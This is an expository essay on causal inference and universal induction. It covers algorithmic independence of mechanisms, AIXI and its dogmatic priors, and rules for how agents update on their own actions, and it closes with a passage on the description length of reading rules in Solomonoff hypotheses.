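Statistical methods for finding causes usually look for independences in the data. They rely on the *causal Markov condition*, under which a variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Suppose opening the valve sets off the alarm, and the alarm makes a guard phone the office. Once we know whether the alarm went off, knowing whether the valve opened doesn't help us predict the call. The same independence holds if the call sets off the alarm and the alarm opens the valve, or if the alarm causes both the call and the opening of the valve.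 Causal graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and tests of independence cannot distinguish them.

Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, point out that n! graphs fit any joint distribution of n variables, which is more than 3.6 million graphs for ten variables. Each graph corresponds to an ordering of the variables, with an arrow from every variable to every later one. A common additional rule, *faithfulness*, is to prefer graphs that imply all the independences in the data. This eliminates many graphs in larger problems, but it doesn't rule out either direction between the valve and the alarm, because the two are dependent.

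### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues ask when observational probabilities could determine interventional ones without further assumptions. They say that the interventional layer *collapses* to the observational layer for a given causal model if every model that shares its observational probabilities also shares its interventional ones. They define collapse from counterfactuals to interventions similarly. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being in that set.

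For every causal model, there is another that predicts the same observations but a different outcome for some intervention. If the variables in the first model depend on each other, then in the second they can all be effects of a single hidden variable, like the pressure in the machine.

One variable can affect another even when the two are statistically independent. In one of the chapter's examples, two fair coins are tossed for each patient. In one model, the first coin determines whether the patient gets a treatment and the second determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the other model, patients get the treatment when the coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose coins land tails and then heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In both models, each combination of treatment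 and recovery has probability 1/4. If officials treated everybody, half would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

The theorem doesn't rule out causal inference. Observations together with suitable assumptions, such as a known causal graph, can determine many interventional probabilities.

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures how much information is missing without such assumptions. The measure is the number of bits needed to describe the interventional answers to an agent that already has the observational ones. One construction amounts to a master switch that turns on ten relays, and ten lamps that each light only if the switch and every relay wired to that lamp are on. An observer sees everything on or everything off, with equal probability, whatever the wiring. Each relay may or may not be wired to each lamp, so there are 2^100 possible wirings.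 Turning off one relay by hand would darken exactly the lamps wired to it, so the interventional answers contain the whole wiring diagram. For most wirings, describing these answers takes close to 100 bits, apart from a constant, and the number of bits grows with the square of the number of variables.

If someone chose the wiring at random, no method based on observation alone could answer every question about interventions correctly with probability above 2^(-100), however much data it had. A preference for short descriptions would lead the agent to a regular diagram, such as one with no wires, and that diagram would almost certainly be wrong.

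Emadi also shows that the gap shrinks to a constant if the agent knows the graph, the hidden influences on different variables are independent, and every combination of values has positive probability. If the agent doesn't know the graph, adding the assumption of faithfulness limits the gap to order n log n bits, roughly the number needed to write down an ordering of n variables. With hidden common causes, the gap can still be of order n bits even when the agent knows the graph of the observed variables.

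### Comparing objects by the information they share

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose an assumption that uses description length to distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. They start from single objects. The information that two strings s and t share is

I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t)

up to a constant, where K(s, t) is the description length of the pair. It is the number of bits saved by describing them together. If two companies sell T-shirts with the same intricate pattern, the saving is large, and we suspect that one designer copied the other or that both copied somebody else. The length of the match is a poor guide. Two people who write down the same thousand bits have probably communicated, unless the bits turn out to be the binary digits of π, which each could have thought of alone. The digits of π have a short description,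 so the two strings share little information in this sense.

The *algorithmic Markov condition* applies the same idea to a causal graph whose variables are strings. Under this condition, a string shares no information with its non-effects once the shortest description of its direct causes is given. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the condition holds exactly when the length of the shortest description of all the strings together equals the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of each string given its direct causes.

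Janzing and Schölkopf derive the algorithmic Markov condition from a model in which a program computes each string from its direct causes and an extra input. The extra inputs take the place of noise and must share no information with each other. They treat this independence as a first principle. They considered arguing that any similarity between two mechanisms would itself need a causal explanation, but rejected the argument as circular because it assumes the link between shared information and causes that they set out to justify.

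This condition can reveal a direction from just two observations, without using probabilities. In a version of one of their examples, a source sends out the same random string of 1,000 bits every time, and a machine trims 100 bits from one end or the other. If it trims opposite ends on two runs, the bits missing from the first output appear in the second. Once we know the first input, the second input adds no information about the first output, as the true graph implies. If the outputs were the causes, the second output should add no information about the first input once we know the first output, but it supplies the missing 100 bits.

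### Independent mechanisms

To apply this to probabilities, Janzing and Schölkopf imagine a source that produces values of X according to P(X), and a machine that turns each value into a value of Y according to P(Y|X). If nobody designed the source and the machine to match, P(X) and P(Y|X) should share no information. This postulate, which Lemeire and Dirkx had already formulated, is called the *independence of mechanisms*. Under it, a causal graph is acceptable only if describing each of its mechanisms separately gives the shortest description of the joint distribution. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) restates the postulate by adding the mechanisms to the causal graph as variables without causes.

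An inequality between the two directions follows. Anyone who has the probabilities of the effect and the probabilities of the cause given the effect can multiply them to get the joint distribution. Up to a constant, then,

K(P(cause, effect)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect))

The postulate says that in the true direction the two sides are equal, again up to a constant:

K(P(cause, effect)) = K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause))

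Putting these together gives

K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect))

The right-hand side is at most twice the left-hand side, because each term on the right describes something that a short program can calculate from the joint distribution.

A counting argument explains why a description in the wrong direction is usually longer. Suppose there are 1,024 possible sources and 1,024 possible machines, so that each takes 10 bits to specify. A description in the true direction specifies one of each, which takes 20 bits. A description in the wrong direction specifies the probabilities of the effect and the probabilities of the cause given the effect. Both sets of probabilities depend on the source and the machine, so each set has up to 1,024² possible versions and takes up to 20 bits. Specifying the two sets separately takes up to 40 bits.

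Janzing and Schölkopf also give an example in which the shared information is easy to see. X is a switch with two equally likely positions, and Y is a reading that follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the switch. Suppose the centres are 10 and 14, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the reading were the cause, one mechanism would have to produce readings in two humps, and another would have to set the switch, with the probability of one position rising along an S-shaped curve as the reading increased. The S-shaped curve would have to be centred on exactly 12, and its steepness would have to match the spacing and width of the humps. Moving its centre to 11.5 while leaving the humps unchanged would distort both bell curves. The two mechanisms would therefore share information, so the postulate rejects this direction without any need to examine the other.

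### The justification from Solomonoff's prior

Lemeire and Janzing (2013), in *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, connect the postulate with the universal prior. They point out that the usual argument for faithfulness assumes a smooth prior over the numbers in a causal model. Such a prior gives probability zero to any exact value, including the values that make one variable an exact copy of another, so assuming faithfulness can lead us to reject a true model merely because one of its mechanisms is simple. For example, if a display copies a sensor exactly and an operator reacts to the display, then once we know the sensor's value, the display's value doesn't help us predict the reaction. The causal graph doesn't imply this independence, so the graph violates faithfulness. The universal prior gives positive probability to everything with a finite description,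 and the independence of mechanisms gives grounds to reject a model only when different mechanisms are suspiciously related.

A short calculation shows why such a relation is unlikely under this prior. Suppose nature draws mechanisms a and b separately, each with probability 2^(-K). If they share k bits, the pair has probability

2^(-K(a)) · 2^(-K(b)) = 2^(-K(a, b)) · 2^(-k)

up to a constant factor. The numbers 2^(-K(a, b)) add up to at most 1 over all pairs, by Kraft's inequality, so the probability that the mechanisms share k bits or more is at most about 2^(-k). A coincidence of 20 bits has a chance of around one in a million.

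This argument depends on the assumption that the mechanisms are drawn separately. A universal prior over whole joint distributions would give the pair a weight of about 2^(-K(a, b)), without the factor of 2^(-k), and so would not penalise shared information. Solomonoff's agent has a prior of this kind, because its hypotheses are probability rules for complete sequences of observations.

### One joint distribution has one description length

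In the valve and alarm example, we can compare the two descriptions by writing each probability as a binary fraction and counting only the digits. The probabilities for "valve causes alarm" are 1/2, 1/4 and 7/8. In binary these are 1/10, 1/100 and 111/1000, which take 14 digits. The probabilities for "alarm causes valve" are 9/16, 1/7 and 7/9, which take 20 digits in binary.

The longer set also shows signs of tuning. The denominators 7 and 9 add up to 16, the denominator of P(Y=1). If we keep 1/7 and 7/9 but change P(Y=1) to 1/2, the probability that the valve is open changes from 1/2 to 29/63, and the probabilities for the alarm given the valve become 7/34 and 49/58. Someone who believes that the alarm causes the valve has to treat the simple numbers in the other direction as a coincidence.

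This apparent evidence that the valve is the cause disappears once a program may use any method to produce the numbers. A program can store 1/2, 1/4 and 7/8 and calculate 9/16, 1/7 and 7/9 from them by Bayes' rule, or store the second set and calculate the first. Both sets of numbers and the joint distribution therefore have the same description length, up to a constant. Solomonoff's agent treats the two sets as one hypothesis, μ, which does not specify a direction of cause.

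The difference is larger when the mechanisms are complicated. Janzing and Schölkopf construct cases in which the cause and the mechanism for the effect each take n bits to describe, while the two parts of the wrong direction take 2n bits each. With n = 1,000, separate descriptions total 2,000 bits in the true direction and 4,000 in the wrong one. If a single program may describe both parts together, the wrong direction is longer by only the few dozen or few hundred bits needed to program Bayes' rule. An agent can therefore clearly tell the direction only if it describes hypotheses as separate mechanisms and counts the full length of each.

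One could argue that even a constant difference in program length is enough to reveal the direction of cause, though the difference depends on the machine. If X causes Y, a program that chooses X first is a little shorter than one that starts with Y, because it needs no inversion step. If that step takes 50 bits, the prior favours the true direction by 2^50 to 1. A language with Bayes' rule as a basic command would nearly eliminate this advantage. The similar argument in the dispute over planners and goals has the same weakness.

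A preference for the shortest program may favour neither direction. In every 16 log entries, the four combinations of valve and alarm occur 6, 2, 1 and 7 times on average. These counts take nine binary digits, fewer than either set of fractions. They correspond to a model in which the roll of a hidden 16-sided die determines both variables, so by this crude measure the best explanation is that neither causes the other.

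### Programs as causal models

A program contains more than its output, however, and some authors treat it as a causal model in its own right. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, explores the consequences of building causal models out of programs. To intervene on a program, one fixes a variable at a chosen value, overrides any instruction that would change it, and runs everything else as before. Three programs could have produced the engineer's log:

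- one flips a fair coin for the valve, then picks the alarm's state with probabilities that depend on the valve;
- another picks the alarm's state first and then the valve's;
- the last rolls the 16-sided die and looks up both.

The programs' outputs have the same distribution, but if someone fixes the valve open, the alarm comes on with probability 7/8 in the first program and 9/16 in the others.

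In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, Ibeling and Icard (2018) give axioms for reasoning about such interventions and compare them with the axioms for systems of equations like Pearl's. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the two approaches are equivalent under suitable conditions. In *Programs as Causal Models*, Chater and Oaksford apply the idea to the mind. They argue that a program's structure supports counterfactuals, and that these can reveal what a mental representation is like.

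Solomonoff's agent does not automatically get causal models by drawing its hypotheses from programs. Programs that predict the same log make conflicting predictions about interventions, and the agent weighs those predictions only by program length.

Matching the program to the world is also a problem. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that a causal model makes predictions about real outcomes only after someone has determined which real actions count as which interventions. Closing the valve by hand may count as do(X=0). Cutting the power may also close the valve, but it is a different intervention because it silences the alarm too. A program on a universal machine only has to print the log. The shortest one might store the log's regularities in compressed form without a variable for the valve, in which case do(X=0)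 has no obvious meaning in it.

### Computable stand-ins

No program can calculate K, so practical methods replace it with something computable. One method assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, Y = f(X) + E. For most choices of the function and the distributions, no model of this form fits in the reverse direction, so if researchers find a fit in only one direction, they take that as the direction of cause.

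Janzing and Steudel show that a more complicated mechanism by which Y causes X could produce data of this form only by coincidence. Given P(X|Y), the additive form determines P(Y) almost completely, leaving only a few numbers to specify. For variables that take m values, where m is prime and addition wraps around as on a clock, P(Y) and P(X|Y) share at least K(P(Y)) − 2 log m bits, up to a constant. If m is 101 and P(Y) takes 500 bits to describe, they share about 487 bits, and independent mechanisms would almost never share that many.

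The argument fails when P(Y) is simple. If X and Y follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, additive models fit in both directions. A mean and a standard deviation are then enough to describe P(Y), and knowing P(X|Y) doesn't shorten the description of those two numbers. Janzing and Steudel conclude that the inference is more reliable when P(Y) is complex.

Other methods, based on minimum description length, choose a class of models, find the best description of the data in each direction, and prefer the direction with the shorter total. Janzing and Schölkopf doubted in 2008 that this comparison followed from the algorithmic Markov condition, because the same sample of X-values affects the estimates of both P(X) and P(Y|X). The estimates can therefore share information even if the true mechanisms don't. They proposed estimating P(Y|X) from a subsample instead, chosen by its X-values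 alone to obscure how often each value occurs in the full data. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) derives a version of the postulate in terms of Kolmogorov complexity that leads directly to practical description-length methods.

Janzing and Steudel call the additive-noise method's results on real data quite encouraging, and the 2021 paper describes methods based on independent mechanisms as highly successful. These results support the methods for data like those tested. They give less support to the universal prior, because each method restricts the permitted mechanisms in advance, which prevents a program from making one causal direction look like the other.

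### Constants, common causes and tuned mechanisms

All these equations hold only up to constants, so a researcher has to decide how much shared information is too much. Janzing and Schölkopf decline to set a threshold and compare the choice to picking a cutoff for a statistical test. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) bounds the errors in the basic rules of algorithmic independence by a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the strings' total length. For a million bits the logarithm is about 20, so thousands of shared bits would stand out unless the multiple were very large. The valve and alarm probabilities take only a few dozen bits in total, and any reasonable constant could be larger than a difference of six bits.

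Another difficulty is that nobody observes probabilities exactly. After 1,000 log entries, the engineer's estimate of P(Y=1) would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, too much to identify the denominators that would reveal the direction. The true value might not be computable. Janzing and Schölkopf also find it artificial to call a coin simple because its probability of heads is 1/π. They suggest describing probabilities only to a certain accuracy. Most distributions of a single binary variable then become simple, so the descriptions of the two directions can differ little in length. The approach is more promising for variables with many possible values. In their construction with n-bit strings, the number of samples needed to identify the mechanisms grows only with the logarithm of n.

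The answer also depends on what one already knows. The DNA of two unrelated people shares a great deal of information, which correctly points to common ancestors. Someone who already has a description of the human genome would find little shared information left to explain. Janzing and Schölkopf accept that causality is relative to background information in this sense.

The postulate can sometimes detect a hidden common cause. Suppose Z is a fixed random string of n bits, and X and Y are noisy copies of it that vary from one observation to the next. Whether X is taken to cause Y or Y to cause X, describing the two mechanisms separately takes about 2n bits, while a model that includes Z takes about n. Both directions fail the test, which suggests that something is missing from the graph. But selection effects and causal loops can also make both directions fail. And if a hidden cause has a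 short description, as the 16-sided die does, the mechanisms share too little information for the test to detect it.

The postulate is least plausible when one mechanism has adapted to another. In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the doctors prescribed the drug mainly to patients whom it could help. Their rule for prescribing therefore contained information about the drug's effects, even though the prescription was the cause and survival was the effect. Eyes that evolved to suit the local light and thermostats that engineers set for a particular climate violate the postulate in the same way. Janzing and Schölkopf would say that the way the mechanisms came about causally explains such a match. That is true, but it doesn't settle which of the original variables is the cause. Officials could avoid the problem by assigning the drug by lottery, because a lottery contains no information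 about the drug's effects.

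## What an agent learns from its own actions

The engineer with the valve log could settle the direction of cause by opening the valve by hand 60 times and noting whether the alarm comes on. If the valve causes the alarm, this happens about seven times in eight. If the alarm or the pressure is the cause, it happens nine times in 16. When the valve is the cause, each trial adds about 0.33 bits of evidence on average, so after 60 trials the odds in favour of that model have typically grown by a factor of about a million. Opening the valve can't separate the other two models, because both predict the same rate. To tell them apart, the engineer has to turn on the alarm by hand and look at the valve, which will be open seven times in nine if the alarm is the cause and half the time if the pressure is.

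An agent that acts can learn things that Solomonoff's agent can't. How much it learns depends on which actions it takes and what it infers from having taken them.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe it as a repeated exchange. At each step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an *environment*, a rule for the percepts that follow from any sequence of actions. The expression

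ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t)

stands for the probability, in environment ν, of receiving these percepts if the agent takes these actions. The percepts up to a given step may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

The universal mixture ξ follows Levin's construction, with lower semicomputable environments in place of semimeasures, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as percepts arrive. The *value* of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows a policy with the highest possible value under ξ. As with M, no program can carry out AIXI exactly.

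An environment is a limited causal model. It gives the result of do(a) for every sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes. It need not give the result of any other intervention, such as changing the pressure in a pipe the agent can't reach.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

As Solomonoff's theorem would suggest, AIXI's predictions converge to the truth for the percepts it receives. Leike and Hutter cite a similar result for rewards, that while AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value approaches the true value with probability 1. There is no such result for the actions it doesn't take. If two environments behave identically when the agent presses a left-hand button but differently when it presses a right-hand one, an agent that always presses left will never change the odds it assigns between them.

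An agent that wants reward will sometimes try the other button out of self-interest. Suppose the left button always pays 0.6, and the right button either always pays 1 or never pays. The agent assigns probability p to the right button always paying 1. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent. If the right button pays, trying it is worth 1, because the agent can go on pressing it. If it doesn't pay, the agent loses one step and returns to the left button, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The trial is worthwhile only if p + 0.54(1 − p) is more than 0.6, so p must be above about 13 per cent.

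An agent that starts with p at 10 per cent never presses the right button. This is optimal given its beliefs, and its predictions about the left button are perfect. Yet p stays at 10 per cent forever, even if the right button would have given a reward of 1 every time. A more patient agent, which discounts rewards by only 1 per cent for each step of delay, would try the button if p were above 1.5 per cent.

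Patience helps here because a bad press loses little reward. If a bad press would instead end all rewards permanently, trying the button would be worth only p, and p would have to be above 60 per cent to justify trying it, however patient the agent was.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter turn this fear of permanent loss into a general construction. Take any computable policy π and the universal mixture ξ from an ordinary machine. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this punishment "hell". Now choose a small number ε and define a new mixture:

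ξ' = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This is also a universal mixture, because it contains every environment on the list with positive weight. Some universal machine therefore produces it.

Suppose an agent plans with ξ' and has followed π so far. Along this path ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no percept can change the odds between them. The share of ν stays at 1/(1+ε), which is 99 per cent if ε is 0.01. The agent expects nothing from departing from π if ν is right and at most 1 otherwise, so a departure is worth at most ε/(1+ε), or 0.0099. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for it. Whenever this is more than ε, following π is the only optimal action:

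value of departing from π ≤ ε/(1+ε) < ε < value of following π

The agent deviates from π only when it expects almost no reward from following it. Until then it never tests the threat against deviating, so the threat remains as credible after a billion steps as it was at the start.

The policy π can be foolish. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With the prior that enforces π, AIXI averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. The agent can tell from the reward whether each answer was right, and therefore what the bit was, so it can learn to foresee exactly which of its answers will be wrong and still give them.

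For prediction, the invariance theorem limits how much an unusual choice of universal machine can worsen the results. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no counterpart to that theorem. They calculate that when ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs a translation program of only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. A predictor could make up for those 7 bits with a few observations, but an agent using the dogmatic machine never makes the relevant ones.

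The figures also weaken one proposal for excluding bad machines, to accept any machine that a short program on a reference machine can imitate. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a program whose length is roughly the description length of π plus that of ε and a fixed overhead. For a policy as simple as "always press left", that program is short, so the proposal would accept the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter say such machines should count as unnatural, and they consider requiring short translations in both directions. For simple policies, their own construction seems to pass that test too, unless the limit on program length is only a few bits.

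Another construction in the paper applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps, and makes it indifferent instead of afraid. The machine reads m random bits before anything else and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over those bits, the agent's percepts no longer depend on its actions, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss, because all its programs are at least m bits long.

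These results also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter suggested scoring an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the prior is defined by the same universal machine that AIXI uses. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to zero, and with a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

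### What exploration restores, and what it risks

The dogmatic prior works because AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. Leike and Hutter describe an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, a standard kind of environment in which the agent can always get back to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayesian policy approaches the best possible value, as the button example suggests.

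For computable environments in general, the usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be optimal. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this. Its shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used to define the prior. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI lacks this property. No agent can make the shortfall itself, rather than its average, tend to zero in every computable environment.

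Exploration therefore removes the dependence on the machine, at least in the long run, but it is dangerous. BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it believes will very likely lose it a great deal of reward. The standard BayesExp meets also compares an agent only with what it can still achieve from its present position. If the right-hand button really does end all reward, an agent that explores enough will eventually press it. Every policy is then worth nothing, so the agent's shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. For this reason, Leike and Hutter doubt that the standard is a good one, and they leave open what should replace it.

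The standard also concerns reward rather than knowledge of causes, so an agent can meet it without distinguishing two environments whose differences never affect its rewards. Some researchers have instead designed agents that seek knowledge for its own sake, which addresses this gap but not the danger.

### Whether an agent's own action is evidence

AIXI's environments take actions as given, so an action alone never changes their weights. Suppose instead that the hypotheses are programs that generate the entire record of an agent's life, including its actions. Each hypothesis then assigns probabilities to actions too, and the agent has to decide whether to use those probabilities when it updates the weights.

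Suppose two hypotheses start with probability 0.5 each. The first gives a certain action probability 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The agent takes the action. If it conditions on this as it would on any other event, the first hypothesis rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the agent treats its action as an intervention, it replaces the mechanism that produces the action with the action itself. Both hypotheses then give the action probability 1, so the probability of each hypothesis stays at 0.5.

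An agent that chooses its actions at random, with the probabilities it predicts for them, can become certain of a hypothesis without learning anything about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one predicting that it will take a certain action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. At the start it takes the action with probability 0.5. After taking it once and conditioning on having done so, it gives the hypotheses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it takes the action again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If this continues, the agent's own random choices make it practically certain of one hypothesis or the other, with even chances of each, although the two may agree completely about how the world responds.

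*Bayesian Causal Induction* (Ortega, 2011) uses a device with a green light and a red light to show what treating actions as interventions can achieve. One hypothesis is that green causes red, the other is that red causes green, and each starts with probability 1/2. Under both, the light that is the cause is on half the time and the other light matches it three times in four, so the two hypotheses assign the same probability to any given combination of lights. Seeing both lights on therefore leaves each hypothesis at 1/2.

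Now the agent switches the green light on by hand, and the red light is on too. If green causes red, this had probability 3/4. If red causes green, the switch had no effect on the red light, which was on with probability 1/2. The first hypothesis therefore rises to

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 3/5

In the second part of the paper, a cable connects the lights to another device with a green spinner and a red spinner. If the agent assumes that the same colour is the cause in both devices, its experiment with the lights also moves its belief about the spinners to 3/5. If it lets the causal directions in the two devices vary independently, it learns nothing about the spinners. Ortega concludes that causal learning in general needs both interventions and limits on the hypotheses, and he asks where those limits come from. A universal prior could supply some of them, since one rule for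 a hundred devices takes fewer bits to state than a hundred separate choices. This would only be a preference for uniform rules, and it would be wrong in a world with mixed devices.

### A universal imitator

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, combines the same rule with a universal mixture. Each hypothesis p is a program that generates complete records of actions and observations. Its weight after some experience is proportional to

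w(p) · ν_p(o_1 | a_1) · ν_p(o_2 | a_1 o_1 a_2) · ν_p(o_3 | a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 a_3) · …

This product has a factor for each observation o and none for the actions, so the agent updates its beliefs only on what it observes. To act, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to these weights and takes the next action that hypothesis specifies. Unlike AIXI, the agent has no built-in goal, and any rewards it receives are ordinary observations.

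The rule that an agent's actions do not count as evidence prevents the agent from learning from its own coin flips. But two programs may agree about all the observations and prescribe different actions, and the agent then has no evidence to favor the one that prescribes better actions.

Ortega's solution is to let the world show the agent what to do. The setup is like a long worksheet of questions. For each question, a hidden coin flip decides whether the world fills in the answer, which the agent can then learn from, or the agent has to write one. The agent doesn't know which will happen when it forms its answer, so it has to prepare the same answer in either case. Ortega compares the agent's answer with the one the world would have written in the same space.

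Let D_t be the relative entropy between the world's probabilities for the t-th answer that the agent writes and the agent's own. Let r be an upper limit on the odds that the coin assigns a space to the agent. Using natural logarithms, Ortega proves that

E[D_1] + E[D_2] + E[D_3] + … ≤ r · ln(1/w(μ))

where μ is the program that describes the world. The proof starts from the answers that the world writes. These are observations, so Solomonoff's argument limits the agent's total expected error in predicting them to ln(1/w(μ)). The coin doesn't depend on what the answer would have been, so the spaces it leaves to the agent are no harder than the others, and the same limit carries over once we multiply it by r.

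If the world's description takes 1,000 bits and the coin is fair, the bound is 693. When each question has a single right answer, the agent's expected number of wrong answers is at most 693, however long the worksheet is. If the agent has to fill in nine out of ten spaces, r is 9 and the bound is about 6,240. Ortega also shows that the agent can learn any computable rule from suitable worksheets, including how to maximise a reward.

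The guarantee depends on the hidden coin. It can fail if the world tends to fill in the easy answers and leave the hard ones, or if the agent can tell from some cue that it will have to write. In the second case, the agent may have one set of habits for watching and another for acting, and the evidence bears only on its habits for watching. Ortega also assumes that the world is a single computable hypothesis that loses no probability, and that the agent can draw samples from a mixture that no program can compute.

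Even when all this holds, the bound covers only how closely the agent imitates, not its beliefs about what would follow from an action that neither it nor the world ever takes. Ortega points out that the agent can separate the surviving hypotheses only through actions for which they predict different outcomes, and the imitator does not seek such actions. He adds that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. If the world would have written something harmful in the space, the agent learns to write that.

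### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take the opposite view of the agent's own actions. Their hypotheses are *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's behaviour and everything around it. When the agent takes action a after history h, it updates the weight of universe λ by

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

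where ρ is the mixture of all the universes. This is the factor that Ortega leaves out, and in the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 it moves the first hypothesis to 0.9.

Meulemans and colleagues deliberately let an agent treat its own actions as evidence about the world, because the world may contain other agents that resemble it. Two copies of the same program, or two programs trained in the same way, tend to make the same choices. One agent's choice is then evidence about what the other will choose, although it doesn't cause the other's choice. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always builds in some connection between an agent's policy and its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because a program can reuse the code.

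The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. An agent that believes its twin will match its choice with probability 0.9 expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the agent instead treats its choice as an intervention, the twin's probability of cooperating is the same whatever the agent does, and defecting is better by at least 1. Both twins then reason this way, so both defect and get 1 each. Philosophers call the first way of choosing *evidential decision theory* and the second *causal decision theory*.

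Besides cooperation, Meulemans and colleagues give a practical reason for using conditioning rather than intervention. Current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. This makes conditioning convenient, but it doesn't show that conditioning gives the right answers about causes.

Self-prediction also raises a technical problem, because an agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge only if the true universe is on its list. AIXI's list doesn't include worlds that contain another AIXI, since AIXI's behaviour is not lower semicomputable. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with a universal predictor that the programs on its own list can query, and they prove that such a predictor exists.

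Ortega's rule and conditioning differ only when the hypotheses assign different probabilities to the agent's action. In the device with two lights, suppose both hypotheses give the same probability to the agent's using the switch. Both rules then lead to 3/5. But if "green causes red" gives that action probability 0.9 and "red causes green" gives it 0.1, conditioning raises the probability of "green causes red" to 93 per cent after one trial, and most of the change comes from the agent's own behaviour. This is sound reasoning if something connects the agent's habits with the wiring, for instance because one engineer designed both. If the connection is only an accident of how two programs are written, the conclusion is unjustified. Ortega's rule is the safer default for questions about what a lever does, but it ignores real evidence when the world contains copies of the agent.

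Conditioning creates a further problem for actions that the agent rarely takes. Suppose universe A has weight 0.999 and assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the agent pressing the right-hand button, while universe B has weight 0.001 and assigns it 0.9. The agent evaluates the button by conditioning on pressing it, which raises B's weight from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent. Its forecast for the untried action therefore comes almost entirely from a universe that it considers very unlikely. If B predicts ruin, the agent stays with the left-hand button and never finds out whether B was right, much as it would with a dogmatic prior. If B predicts a fortune, the agent presses the right-hand button and soon learns the truth, so only discouraging false beliefs persist. Under Ortega's rule, B would keep its weight of 0.1 per cent.

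## Hypotheses about where the observations come from

Every hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory must generate the agent's own record, as must Ortega's programs and the universes of Meulemans and colleagues. A theory of physics describes a world, but the agent needs a forecast of the bits that reach one particular camera, so the theory alone is not yet a hypothesis in this sense.

### From a world to a data stream

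A program that predicts a camera by simulating physics has three parts: the laws, the starting conditions, and a *reading rule*, which finds the camera in the simulated world and turns what happens there into bits. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a formula of this kind from Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory:

length = K(laws) + K(starting conditions | laws) + K(reading rule | laws, starting conditions)

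Here K(a | b) is the description length of a for a machine that already has b.

The reading rule can take many bits to specify. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 14 billion years old. Coordinates for one cubic millimetre of it take about 300 bits, and a time coordinate for one millisecond takes about 70 more. The rule must then follow the camera as the Earth moves and convert light on a sensor into pixel values. All these bits lower the hypothesis's prior weight, just as the bits that specify its physics do.

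For this reason the program with the shortest laws need not be the shortest program. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, compares several ways to predict what somebody will type next. One program simulates the typist's immediate surroundings, a second simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning. The typist is easiest to find in the first, but its starting conditions must describe a room and a brain. The universe probably began in a much simpler state, from which the laws produce rooms and brains without further description. The third program therefore has shorter starting conditions, but it needs much of its length to locate the typist.

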